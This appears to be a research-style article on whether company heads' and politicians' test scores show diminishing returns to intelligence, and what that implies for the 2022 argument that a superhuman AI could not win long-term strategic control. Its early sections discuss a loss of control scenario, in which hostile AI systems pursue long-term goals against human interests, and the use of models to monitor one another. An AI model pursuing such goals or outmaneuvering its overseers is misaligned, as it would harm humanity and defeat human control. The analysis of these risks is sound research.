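# What measured returns to cognitive ability in executive roles imply for AI strategic advantage

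## What is the argument from executives' test scores to the limits of AI?

People who run companies and countries tend to score above average on tests of cognitive ability, but not very far above, and members of some less powerful professions score higher. Cognitive ability, often called general intelligence, is whatever performance on tests of reasoning, verbal and spatial skill has in common. Psychologists usually report it as an IQ. Economists study leaders' scores to learn how firms and voters choose them. The scores also figure in a debate about whether an AI far more intelligent than any human would be far better at long-term strategy, and could therefore outmaneuver humanity.

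Sweden has unusually good records because its army tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan et al., 2017) matched the army's results with tax and occupation registers. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7 on a nine-step scale, while medical doctors averaged 7.4. Yet the company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors, about 1.93 million kronor a year compared with 640,000.

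In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman based an argument about AI on these figures in an essay called *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They doubted that an AI could win control through "3-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too deep for people to follow. They reasoned that if extra intelligence greatly helped people who make long-range decisions, the people at the top would be much cleverer than they are. A superhuman AI should therefore gain less from its intelligence as a chief executive than as an engineer.

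### What the tests measure

The army's written test covers problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. Most men took it at 18, before university could affect the result, and they had reason to try hard because better scores led to more rewarding postings. The army reports the result as a stanine, a nine-step score with a mean of 5 and steps half a standard deviation (SD) wide. The SD measures how spread out scores are. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and one SD equals 15 IQ points. Step 5 covers the middle fifth of test-takers, and step 9 covers the top 4%.

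Subtracting 5 from a stanine average and halving the result converts it to SDs. That puts the heads of large firms 0.85 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 113, and the doctors 1.2 SD above it, an IQ of 118. The doctors' lead of five IQ points is small. It is more surprising that the company heads score so modestly, given how much their decisions matter and how much firms pay them.

Noncognitive ability covers traits such as emotional stability, persistence, initiative and sociability. In Sweden a psychologist rated it in an interview, also from 1 to 9, but only for men who had scored at least 5 on the written test. Dal Bó and colleagues call this rating the leadership score. Heads of large firms score 6.8 on it and doctors 6.5, the reverse of their order on the written test. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer likewise found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) that Swedish chief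 executives differ from other high-skill professions most in noncognitive ability.

A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). Among Swedish men, the cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34, so a man who scores one SD above the mean on the written test will, on average, score about a third of an SD above the mean in the interview, though many such men score well above or below that.

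### The argument, step by step

Barak and Edelman did not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. To take control from humanity, an AI would have to beat people at long-term strategy, meaning plans that play out over years and depend on what many others do.
2. The main edge of AI over people will be its capacity to process a lot of information quickly. In humans, IQ and similar scores approximate that capacity.
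3. If that capacity were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, roughly 3 SD above the mean.
4. They don't. Swedish members of parliament average about 0.7 SD above the mean, and the heads of the largest firms 0.85.
5. So the capacity has diminishing returns in long-term strategy: each further unit of it adds less than the one before.
6. An AI chief executive would therefore have little edge over a human one, though an AI engineer might well dominate a human engineer.

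The claim that leaders don't come from the top 0.1% is well supported, at least for Sweden. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and everyone at that level scores 9 on the army's scale. The leaders' average is 6.7, far below that.

The argument depends on the preceding claim that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if information processing were what the job needed. Barak and Edelman defend this claim in a footnote. They allow that companies might all do better with smarter chief executives than they now have, but doubt that such a situation would last, given how much companies already pay for the post. They also argue that returns diminish because the world is too chaotic for even a brilliant forecaster to see far ahead.

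They expected AI to surpass people within a few decades in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, so they were not sceptical about AI in general. For the sake of argument, they also granted that some future system would far outperform all humans across many fields. They presented their claims as more likely true than false, not as proven.

### Short-term and long-term goals

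The contrast between the engineer and the chief executive depends on the distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal. A goal is long-term if its planning horizon is comparable to that of taking over the world in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Devising a company strategy to maximise market value over a decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game, picking stocks for the best return next week and designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given load are short-term goals.

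Designing a bridge counts as a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. In practice, a goal is short-term if someone can judge the product on its own merits when it is finished. A ten-year strategy doesn't qualify, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

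Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve something the managers can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that may have no short explanation, just as a chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that exist only as an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman find it plausible that AI advisers would be useful, but they see little to no evidence that such inscrutable strategies succeed outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

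Occupations do not divide neatly by time horizon. A reader commented on the essay that many companies plan only for the next quarter, while scientists pursue very long programmes (Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Perelman turned it into a proof). If that is right, comparing doctors with company heads is a rough way of comparing short horizons with long ones.

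### What the conclusion was for

Barak and Edelman address what they call the loss of control scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own that conflict with human interests, and end up destroying much or all of humanity. They argue that this scenario requires a powerful AI with long-term goals and also that, in several key domains, *only* AIs with such goals are powerful, so that anyone who sticks to short-term systems falls badly behind. The second condition matters because a hostile AI would face people equipped with short-term AI for writing code, securing networks and doing research. If extra intelligence adds little to long-term strategy, people with those tools could compete with the hostile AI.

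The executives' scores are only one support for this view. Barak and Edelman also suggest that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term modules from long-term systems, and that training by trial and error gets much harder as the horizon grows. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a run of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time. A reader who rejects the evidence about chief executives could therefore still share some of Barak and Edelman's doubts about an AI takeover.

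### Appointment, pay and performance

A return to ability is how much an outcome rises with one more standard deviation of ability. For executive roles, the outcome can be the chance of getting the job, pay in the job, or the organisation's results. People easily confuse these returns, which can differ in size. A board that hires for charm might pass over clever candidates who would have run the firm better. Cognitive ability would then have a small return in appointments and a large one in performance. Pay might rise with ability simply because the biggest firms can afford the ablest people, even if those people improve results only slightly.

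The table that Barak and Edelman took from Dal Bó and colleagues shows who holds each kind of post and what they earn, but not how well their firms or towns did. Adams and colleagues also concentrate on pay and on who gets to the top, and when they call the traits they measured "necessary but not sufficient", they mean for getting to the top. The conclusion about AI, however, is about performance, and only the footnote about companies not passing up profits connects it to this evidence.

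Performing well is also different from beating rivals. If a side's chance of winning each independent skirmish with an opponent rises slightly, from 50% to 55%, it will win the majority of 101 skirmishes about 84% of the time. But an AI could plan much better than any human does today and still have no strategic advantage, if its human opponents have equally good AI advisers. Barak and Edelman therefore ask their readers to imagine a fully AI firm competing against a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, rather than against the firms of 2022.

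Barak has since relied more on this point. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power. His example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present weapons but today is a poor pariah state. He accepts that a hostile superintelligence with no equals would doom humanity, but he hopes that many actors will have superintelligent systems and that the well-behaved ones will dominate.

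### What the authors have said since

In 2022, the reassurance was that intelligence doesn't help much with long-term strategy, but by 2025 it was that the other side will have plenty of intelligence too.

Barak, who now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard, went further in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a summarised chain of reasoning 125 pages long, and says the model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". This departs little from the 2022 essay, which never called such a system impossible. People can check a finished proof, so it counts as a short-term product in the essay's terms. The same applies to the trend Barak assumed in *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* (2025), where the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months.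 At that rate, a system that can manage a day's work would manage a working year's about four years later, but a year of programming still produces software someone can test.

Another passage in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is harder to reconcile with the old view. Barak writes that a player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict its opponent's strategy and could have strategies that the opponent doesn't know exist. This sounds a lot like three-dimensional chess, although he is talking about attackers and defenders in general, not about company strategy over decades.

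Barak still thinks loss of control is unlikely, though he does not rule it out. His reasons are now mostly about how models behave. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reports exponential growth in capabilities but no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use models to monitor one another. He has said this could change if models began to show long-term goals of their own that persisted across tasks. The July 2026 essay does not mention the argument from executives' scores.

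In comments under the 2022 essay, which he marked as his own opinions and not Barak's, Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He wrote that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. He still argued that even if smarter chief executives would perform better, short-term AI tools might provide the same boost. Edelman is now agent security lead at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his staff page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

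### Where the argument could fail

The argument has a lot of joints, and a break at any of these would weaken it:

- The Swedish averages may not hold for other countries, for women, or for the very largest companies.
- An ability can help at every level and still be only moderately high among those who get the job, if the job also demands other things that are rare.
- Boards and voters may be bad at spotting cognitive ability, or may not look for it, and the cleverest people may prefer other careers.
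- High pay may not push companies towards the executives who would do the most for them.
- Unpredictability may limit forecasting without limiting strategy to the same degree, since a good strategist can also react faster or keep more options open.
- IQ may be a poor stand-in for what AI brings, which could include speed, memory and the ability to run many copies at once.
- Returns that flatten between an IQ of 115 and one of 145 may not stay flat far beyond the human range.
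- A takeover may not need superior long-term strategy at all, if a large enough lead in hacking or technology would do. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at both.

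## How able are the people who run companies and countries?

The heads of Sweden's largest companies did well on the army's tests at 18, but tens of thousands of men who never ran a large company did as well or better. Adams and colleagues matched the test records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company registers for 2004 to 2010. They found about 26,000 who headed a firm at some point in those years, excluding banks, insurers and firms with fewer than five employees.

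Most of these men ran small businesses. Only 148 headed a "large" firm, meaning one with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets. The table gives average scores on the army's nine-step scale.

| Group | Men | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability | Height (cm) | Income (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 | 400 |
| Heads, assets under 100 million kronor | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 | 752 |
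| Heads, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 181.4 | 1,773 |
| Heads, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 181.6 | 3,402 |
| Heads, over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 | 6,219 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 | 834 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 | 572 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 | 761 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 6.21 | 180.7 | 1,071 |

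The chief executives of the 148 large firms average 7.16 in cognitive ability, an IQ of about 116. That is higher than the 6.7 that Barak and Edelman used, because their figure covers every firm with at least 250 employees, and most of those are much smaller. The doctors' lead shrinks to between two and three IQ points when they are compared with the large-firm chief executives. Engineers have no lead over this group, which is a problem for an argument that contrasts engineers with chief executives.

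The median large-firm head scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. There seems to be a minimum level of cognitive ability, since 11 of the 148 heads scored 5, one scored 4 and none scored lower. Scores above that minimum vary widely. A quarter of the heads fell below the 70th percentile of all men, and 25 got the top score.

### Who gets appointed

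Adams and colleagues estimated how a man's chance of heading a firm of any size in a given year changes with his noncognitive ability, cognitive ability and height. The average chance is 1.11%. With the other traits held fixed, an increase of one SD adds 0.59 percentage points for noncognitive ability, 0.31 for cognitive ability and 0.12 for height. Noncognitive ability makes up 58% of the three effects combined, cognitive ability 31% and height 12% (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). At these rates, an extra centimetre of height raises the chance about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

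When cognitive ability is the only trait in the model, one more SD adds 0.55 points. Controlling for noncognitive ability and height removes a little under half of this apparent return in appointments.

These weights mostly describe small firms, since 84% of the heads ran one. Cognitive ability matters relatively more in larger firms. Among men who already head a firm, one more standard deviation of cognitive ability is associated with controlling about 25% more assets, and one more of noncognitive ability with about 26%. Scores for induction and verbal comprehension, which psychologists tie most closely to general intelligence, rise most with firm size, while scores for technical comprehension rise least.

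Adams and colleagues combined the traits into a single measure using the 58-31-12 weights. The median large-firm head scores higher than 95% of men on it, a better rank than he has on any one trait. More than 60,000 men still score higher than he does. Some of them became doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 were working as corporate managers, and 3,610 of those headed smaller firms. So for every large-firm head, there were more than 100 managers who scored higher than the median head but didn't get such a job. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many turned one down, and suggest that experience, connections, luck and qualities the army didn't measure explain why these managers didn't run large firms.

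Founders run their firms without having been chosen by a board. In family firms still run by the founding generation, the head averages 5.77 in cognitive ability, compared with 6.29 for heads of firms outside family control. Part of the gap arises because family firms are smaller, but founders still score about 0.23 SD lower when Adams and colleagues adjust for size. Many of these founders had nevertheless built successful businesses.

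### What the traits explain about pay

The median large-firm head earns more than 99.9% of the population, but he ranks only in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for the three traits combined. On average, large-firm heads earn about 12 times as much as men outside the high-paid professions in the table. Adjusting for the three traits, which the army measured, reduces that to 9.7 times. On the logarithmic scale economists use for pay, the traits explain only 10% of the premium, compared with 23% to 29% for doctors, lawyers and engineers.

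Among company heads, pay rises with ability. A one standard deviation increase in cognitive ability is associated with about 13% more pay, compared with 11% for noncognitive ability and 5% for height. Among men running firms of equal size, the figures drop to roughly 7%, 5% and 2%. This pattern fits an assignment model, in which more talented executives are matched to larger firms because a slightly better decision is worth more money there.

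The traits predict firm size and pay only loosely, though, so two heads with identical scores often run very different firms for very different salaries. Together with controls for the calendar year and the year of the test, the traits account for 7% of the variation in firm size and 9% of the variation in pay. The controls alone would account for about 2.5% of each. Firm size with the same controls accounts for 39% of the variation in pay. A trait can explain little of the variation and still have a decent return, such as the 13% more pay per SD found here.

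The pattern is similar among high earners in other professions. Doctors who earn as much as the heads of large firms average 7.45 in cognitive ability, no higher than doctors in general. In noncognitive ability they average 6.92, compared with 6.37 for all doctors.

### Management style and results

The Swedish evidence is thinnest on performance, which matters most for the argument about AI. Adams and colleagues studied 1,683 chief executives whom they could follow across at least two firms. For each man, they estimated how much a firm's policies and profits differed under him from those of the same firm under other chief executives. They then checked whether these differences correlated with his scores at 18.

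Adams and colleagues examined investment, acquisitions, debt, cash holdings, dividends and operating return on assets (profit before interest and tax, divided by the firm's assets). Of the 18 possible links between the three traits and these six outcomes, three were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. All three involve cognitive ability. Cleverer heads borrowed more, made more acquisitions and had *lower* operating returns. Adams and colleagues attribute the extra borrowing to a better grasp of the tax advantages of debt. The traits and the test-year controls together explain only 1.5% to 3.1% of the differences between heads.

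The negative link with operating returns is small. Each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability is associated with a return about 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average return of 9.5%. Adams and colleagues suspect reverse causation, with struggling firms deliberately hiring better executives. The result is also fragile, since the estimate fell to about 0.5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they required at least six yearly observations per executive instead of four.

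The result rules out a large positive correlation, since even in the stricter sample the margin of error allows a gain of at most about half a percentage point per SD. It does not show that clever executives are bad for business. Nor does it settle whether ability has a positive effect, because firms and executives choose each other, and Adams and colleagues warn that this matching can hide the link between an executive's talent and a firm's results.

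### Mayors and members of parliament

Barak and Edelman relied on a table from Dal Bó and colleagues that describes Sweden in 2011. Its test scores cover only the men in each group.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Years of schooling | Earnings (thousand kronor) | People in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated to a municipal council, not elected | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 286 | 24,535 |
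| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 13.8 | 379 | 8,870 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 679 | 247 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 802 | 320 |
| Company heads, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 676 | 6,825 |
| Company heads, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 1,046 | 6,885 |
| Company heads, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 15.4 | 1,926 | 1,470 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 640 | 29,514 |
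| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 17.0 | 568 | 5,308 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 530 | 248 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 513 | 306 |

Mayors have similar cognitive and leadership scores to the heads of medium-sized companies but earn about two thirds as much. Academics have high cognitive scores but some of the lowest leadership scores in the table. The doctors' lead is less surprising because Swedish universities admitted students entirely on their school grades, so future doctors had to meet an academic requirement that mayors and company heads do not.

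The politicians' averages depend somewhat on the years chosen. When Dal Bó and colleagues pool six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors average 6.4 in cognitive ability. Members of parliament average 6.7, the same as heads of firms with 250 or more employees in 2011.

Scores rise at each step from candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. Privileged upbringing alone doesn't explain this. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers is 70% as large as their lead over men in general, and councillors' fathers had incomes close to those of the whole population. Parties also seem to promote more able candidates. The candidate at the top of a party's list scores higher on average than those below, and the pattern is stronger where elections are close.

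Still, it is a stretch to say that these people run the country. Most of Sweden's 349 members of parliament have little individual power, and Dal Bó and colleagues give no separate figures for ministers or prime ministers. They note that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities spend about a quarter of national income and employ a fifth of the workforce. Yet the mayors score slightly lower than the members of parliament.

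### Two ratings from the psychologist

The leadership score in this table differs from the noncognitive score that Adams and colleagues use. Grönqvist and Lindqvist (2015) explain in *The Making of a Manager* that the noncognitive score was the psychologist's rating of how well each conscript would cope with the psychological demands of military service. The leadership score rated a man's potential as an officer and was given only to men who scored at least 5 on the written test.

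The two ratings draw on similar qualities but cover different men. Only men who scored 5 or more on the written test received a leadership score. About 65% of the men in Adams and colleagues' sample scored that high, so roughly a third of Swedish men have no leadership score. This hardly affects the results for heads of the largest firms, only one of whom scored below 5, but it matters more for heads of small firms, about 17% of whom did. The correlation of 0.34 between cognitive and leadership scores also covers only men with both scores, and could well be higher among all men.

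The psychologist saw the conscript's written test result and other information before the interview, so neither rating is independent of the test. If psychologists rated 18-year-olds more generously because they had scored well, some of the 58% weight on noncognitive ability belongs to cognitive ability.

The army also used the scores to decide whom to train as platoon officers. A conscript needed at least 6 on the written test and at least 6 or 7 for leadership, depending on the rank. Grönqvist and Lindqvist compared men just above and just below the cognitive thresholds and found that this training raised the chance of being a civilian manager in one's thirties by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 6.7%. So a good score at 18 may have helped some men into management simply because it qualified them for officer training.

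### Why American estimates are higher

American estimates of company heads' cognitive ability are much higher. In *Investigating America's elite*, Wai (2013) estimated that 38.6% of the heads of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, were probably in the top 1% of cognitive ability. He put the share at 41.0% for senators, 40.9% for federal judges, 45.0% for billionaires and 20.6% for members of the House of Representatives. In Sweden, only 17% of large-firm heads were in the top 4%, a far easier standard to meet.

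The share for company heads is also stable over time. Wai and Heiner Rindermann later found that it ranged from 37.5% to 41.0% across four dates between 1996 and 2014, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015).

Wai had no test scores for these people, so he inferred their ability from where they had studied. He counted someone as in the top 1% if they had attended one of 29 colleges where the median student scored at least 1400 out of 1600 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, the main American admissions test. A score of 1400 put a student in the top 3% of those who took the test, and only about a third of American 17-year-olds took it. He also counted graduates of the 12 law schools and 12 business schools with the highest admission scores, graduate students at the most selective universities, and people who had attended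 Oxford, Cambridge or the Indian Institutes of Technology.

The SAT is a fair stand-in for general cognitive ability, as Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) argue in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*. But inferring a person's score from their college introduces error. At Cornell, the median was exactly 1400, so half the students scored below that. Selective colleges also admit athletes and the children of alumni with lower scores, as Wai acknowledges. He expects the error to cancel out because many very able people attend cheaper colleges or stay close to home. But it won't cancel out if a disproportionate share of the students who later run big companies were well connected, which seems quite likely.

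Another problem is that Wai used admission scores from 2013 for people who were on average 57 and had mostly gone to college in the 1970s. He points out that the ranking of the top universities has barely changed in a century, but those universities could still have been less selective in the 1970s than they were in 2013.

Some of the gap between the countries could be real, because Fortune 500 companies are bigger than most of the Swedish ones and recruit from a population about 30 times as large. But company size alone can't explain it. If American heads' scores varied as much as Swedish heads' scores do, Wai's 38.6% would imply an average IQ of about 132, some 16 points above the Swedish average. In the upper Swedish size bands, a tenfold increase in a firm's assets goes with only about two extra IQ points. The true American average is probably between 116 and 132, but nobody has tested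 the executives.

Even the high estimate is well below the 145 that Barak and Edelman said one should expect if raw intelligence were the key to the job. If it is correct, though, "not far above average" is a poor description of American chief executives.

### What the top step hides

The Swedish army's scale gives the same top score to everyone with an IQ above about 126, so a man who just reached that level scores the same as the cleverest man in Sweden.

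The scale's ceiling does little to weaken the claim that company heads don't generally come from the top 0.1%, since 83% of the large-firm heads missed even the top 4%. The ceiling also has little effect on the average. If all 25 heads on the top step had an IQ of 145, the true average for the 148 large-firm heads would be only two or three points higher than the scale suggests.

The scale does obscure how the cleverest men fare. About 1,270 men in the sample belong to the top 0.1%. If four of them had become heads of large firms, men of that ability would be 27 times as common in those jobs as in the population, and the averages in both tables would look exactly as they do now. An average describes the people who hold a job, and it can stay modest even if the odds of getting the job rise steeply with ability.

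Adams and colleagues had scores from the separate parts of the test, so when they studied pay they could divide the top step into quarters, each with about 1% of men. That helps show whether returns flatten at the top, but even a 1% slice is ten times as large as the group Barak and Edelman had in mind.

### Who is missing from the records

Sweden conscripted only men, so the Swedish data have no test scores for women, who made up 42% of members of parliament and 25% of mayors in the pooled elections. Wai's American data do include women, but only 17 of them headed Fortune 500 companies. Ten of the 17 had attended a school Wai classes as elite, a higher share than among the men. Wai takes this as a sign that women needed to be smarter than men to become chief executives, although with only 17 women the difference could easily be luck.

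The records also leave out anyone born before 1951, so the oldest company heads in the study by Adams and colleagues were 59. Executives older than that are common at the top of very large firms.

Adams and colleagues doubt that other countries would look very different from Sweden. Sweden has about 50% more companies per head on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest than the United States or Britain, and its medium-sized firms are among the best managed anywhere. This is decent evidence that Swedish boards choose carefully, but weaker evidence that boards elsewhere look for the same qualities, or that the 148 heads of Sweden's largest firms resemble the people who run the world's biggest companies.

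Finally, the large-firm heads took the test in 1977 on average, about 30 years before Adams and colleagues observed them in the job. Some people develop late, and if boards notice and promote them, company heads will be more able in their fifties than their scores at 18 suggest.

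## Does the link between ability and success flatten at the top?

Researchers in the Nordic countries have reached opposite answers. Among Swedish men, average cognitive ability stops rising with pay at around the top tenth of earners, while among Finnish and Norwegian men it rises fastest there. These findings describe how able the top earners are, not how much the ablest people earn. The Swedish finding therefore supports Barak and Edelman's argument, which requires diminishing returns to ability, less clearly than it seems to, and the Finnish and Norwegian finding counts against it less clearly.

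### Two questions that sound alike

Imagine 1,000 men with three levels of ability and three levels of pay. The table shows how many men fall into each combination.

| IQ | Men | Earn €40,000 | Earn €80,000 | Earn €160,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 756 | 40 | 4 | €42,600 |
| 115 | 180 | 125 | 50 | 5 | €54,400 |
| 130 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 | €66,000 |
| Average IQ | | 102.4 | 110.5 | 110.5 | |

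Earnings in the last column rise steadily, by nearly €12,000 for each extra 15 IQ points. Average IQ in the bottom row rises with earnings and then levels off, so that men on €160,000 are no cleverer on average than men on €80,000. Yet a man with an IQ of 130 is ten times as likely to earn €160,000 as a man with an IQ of 100.

The bottom row goes flat because, in this example, one in eleven of the men who reach €80,000 goes on to €160,000, whatever his IQ. Ability helps men reach €80,000, and luck determines which of them reach €160,000. A plateau in the bottom row therefore shows that ability has stopped sorting people at that point, but not that extra ability has stopped raising pay.

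Barak and Edelman reasoned from figures like those in the bottom row.

### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the army test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rises strongly with wages over most of the range but levels off above about €60,000 a year, at roughly one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% score slightly lower than the men just below them, even though they earn twice as much as the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Ability shows a similar but weaker plateau in the most prestigious occupations.

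The three sociologists expected something like this because they think family background and early luck decide who gets the very best jobs. They drew on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Highly skilled people are rare, and they already succeed so often that earlier successes help them little. Moderately skilled people are common, and a few get an early lucky run that carries them to the top. The most successful group can then have a lower average skill than the group below it, even though more skill improves anyone's chances.

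So even the slight dip among the top 1% doesn't show that very high ability is a handicap, and Keuschnigg and colleagues don't claim that it is. They conclude that ability doesn't explain differences among high wages, which is also true of the two upper pay groups in the table above.

### The steeper slope in Finland and Norway

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) applies the Swedish paper's analysis to Finnish records, using army tests of men born between 1962 and 1974 and their average earnings from age 35 to 45. The Finnish curve closely resembles the Swedish one up to the 90th percentile of earnings, then gets steeper. Average ability is 8 percentile points higher at the 90th percentile of earnings than at the 80th, and another 12 points higher in the top percentile.

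In the top percentile of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest score on the army's nine-step scale. That score was intended for 4% of test-takers, but rising scores had made it more common, so comparing 29% with 4% overstates the difference. In Sweden, the share with the highest score is flat between the 90th and 97th percentiles of wages and falls steeply above that.

Terviö also found that men's average earnings rank rises almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of cognitive ability, and slightly faster above that. The curves are much the same for noncognitive ability, which the Finnish army measures with 218 yes-or-no questions.

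Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then extended the work to Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the top percentile of earners scores one SD higher than median earners, who score only about half an SD higher than the bottom percentile. The link is steepest at the top whether one predicts earnings from ability or ability from earnings, and very low scores are almost absent among the top earners.

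Marginal Revolution connects this with a claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart, which is stronger than the figures support. An advantage of one SD over the median earner puts the average member of the top 1% at an IQ of about 115, roughly where the Swedish plateau lies. The slope differs between countries much more than the level does.

### What a straight line would look like

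Much of the steepness at the top comes from ranking people by percentile, so it is weaker evidence of increasing returns than it seems. Men at the 50th and 51st percentiles earn nearly the same amount, but the top percentile includes both the well paid and the extremely rich, so one percentile step there spans a much larger difference in income.

If ability and success both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.4 all the way up, a group's average ability, in SDs, is 0.4 times its average success. The 90th percentile of success is 1.28 SD above the mean, so men at that level would average 0.51 SD above the mean in ability. Men in the top percentile average 2.67 SD above the mean in success, so they would average 1.07 SD above it in ability. These figures are very close to what Bratsberg and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence against flattening among the top 1% of earners,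 but it doesn't show that returns grow.

By the same arithmetic, Barak and Edelman's benchmark of an IQ of about 145 for leaders looks too high. Sweden's 148 large-firm heads came from about 1.27 million tested men. If they were the 148 most successful men on a scale like this one, they would average about 3.9 SD above the mean in success and 1.6 SD above it in ability, an IQ of about 124. An average of 145 would require a correlation between ability and success of about 0.77, far higher than any in the Nordic data.

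The real heads average about 116, below 124. The line may bend somewhere near the top, or running a large firm may depend less on cognitive ability than earning a good salary does. But about 21 of the 29 points between 116 and 145 would remain even if returns never diminished, so a modest average among leaders is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

### Why Sweden might differ

The three countries are similar, and all have mass conscription and good registers, so it is odd that they differ only in the top tenth of earners. Terviö called the reason a mystery in 2023. Some possible explanations look much more plausible than others.

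**Sample construction.** The Swedish team kept 59,387 of the 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, about one in eleven, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Wash Park Prophet (2023), a lawyer's blog. The men had to be Swedish-born, to have taken the test in a year when nearly everyone did, and to have an unbroken 11-year record centred on the age of 40. The rule on starting dates excludes anyone who began work before 1991, so a man born in 1965 is included only if he started at 25 or later. Terviö found that requiring 11 complete years of earnings made little difference in Finland, but the 2023 note doesn't test the Swedish rule on starting dates. Sample construction still seems one of the likelier explanations, although it isn't obvious why that rule would distort only the top tenth.

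Chance probably doesn't explain why Sweden lacks a rise as large as Finland's. The Swedish top 1% contains only about 590 men, but that is enough to estimate their average IQ to within about a point either way, so a rise that large would have shown up.

In *IQ & Income*, the pseudonymous blogger persistentruminator suggests that the Swedish study measured men too early in their careers. Reading the paper's charts by eye, the blogger finds that 20 years into men's careers, ability still rises with pay among high earners, though more slowly than among lower earners. This might be part of the explanation, but Terviö chose ages 35 to 45 for the Finnish data to match the main Swedish analysis, and narrowing the range to 35–40 barely changed the Finnish curve.

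Changes in the tests and their scoring probably don't explain the flattening. The Finnish army kept the same score boundaries for years while conscripts' results rose. When it reset them in 1996, the average stanine, a score on a nine-step scale, fell from 5.87 to 5.17 in a single year. Terviö avoided this problem by using the raw scores, and the curve kept its shape, so the coarseness of the nine-step scale is unlikely to be the cause either. *Thinking positively*, a genetic study of high intelligence, reports that Sweden used three versions of its test between 1970 and 2009, and the Swedish pay study includes men who took each version. Combining the versions could blur the results, but it's hard to see why it would do so only for the best-paid men.

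In the Finnish register that Terviö used, every wage in the top percentile is replaced by that percentile's median. This capping should make the Finnish curve look flatter at the top, so it can't explain why the curve is steeper. But because almost 90% of the yearly wage figures within the top 1% are capped, the 2023 note provides little evidence about differences within that group.

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured earnings as wages, while Terviö also included income from running a business. Leaving out business income made little difference in Finland. But owners can also take their income as dividends or let the value of the firm grow, and the two countries may distinguish earnings from capital income differently.

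**Test coverage and effort**

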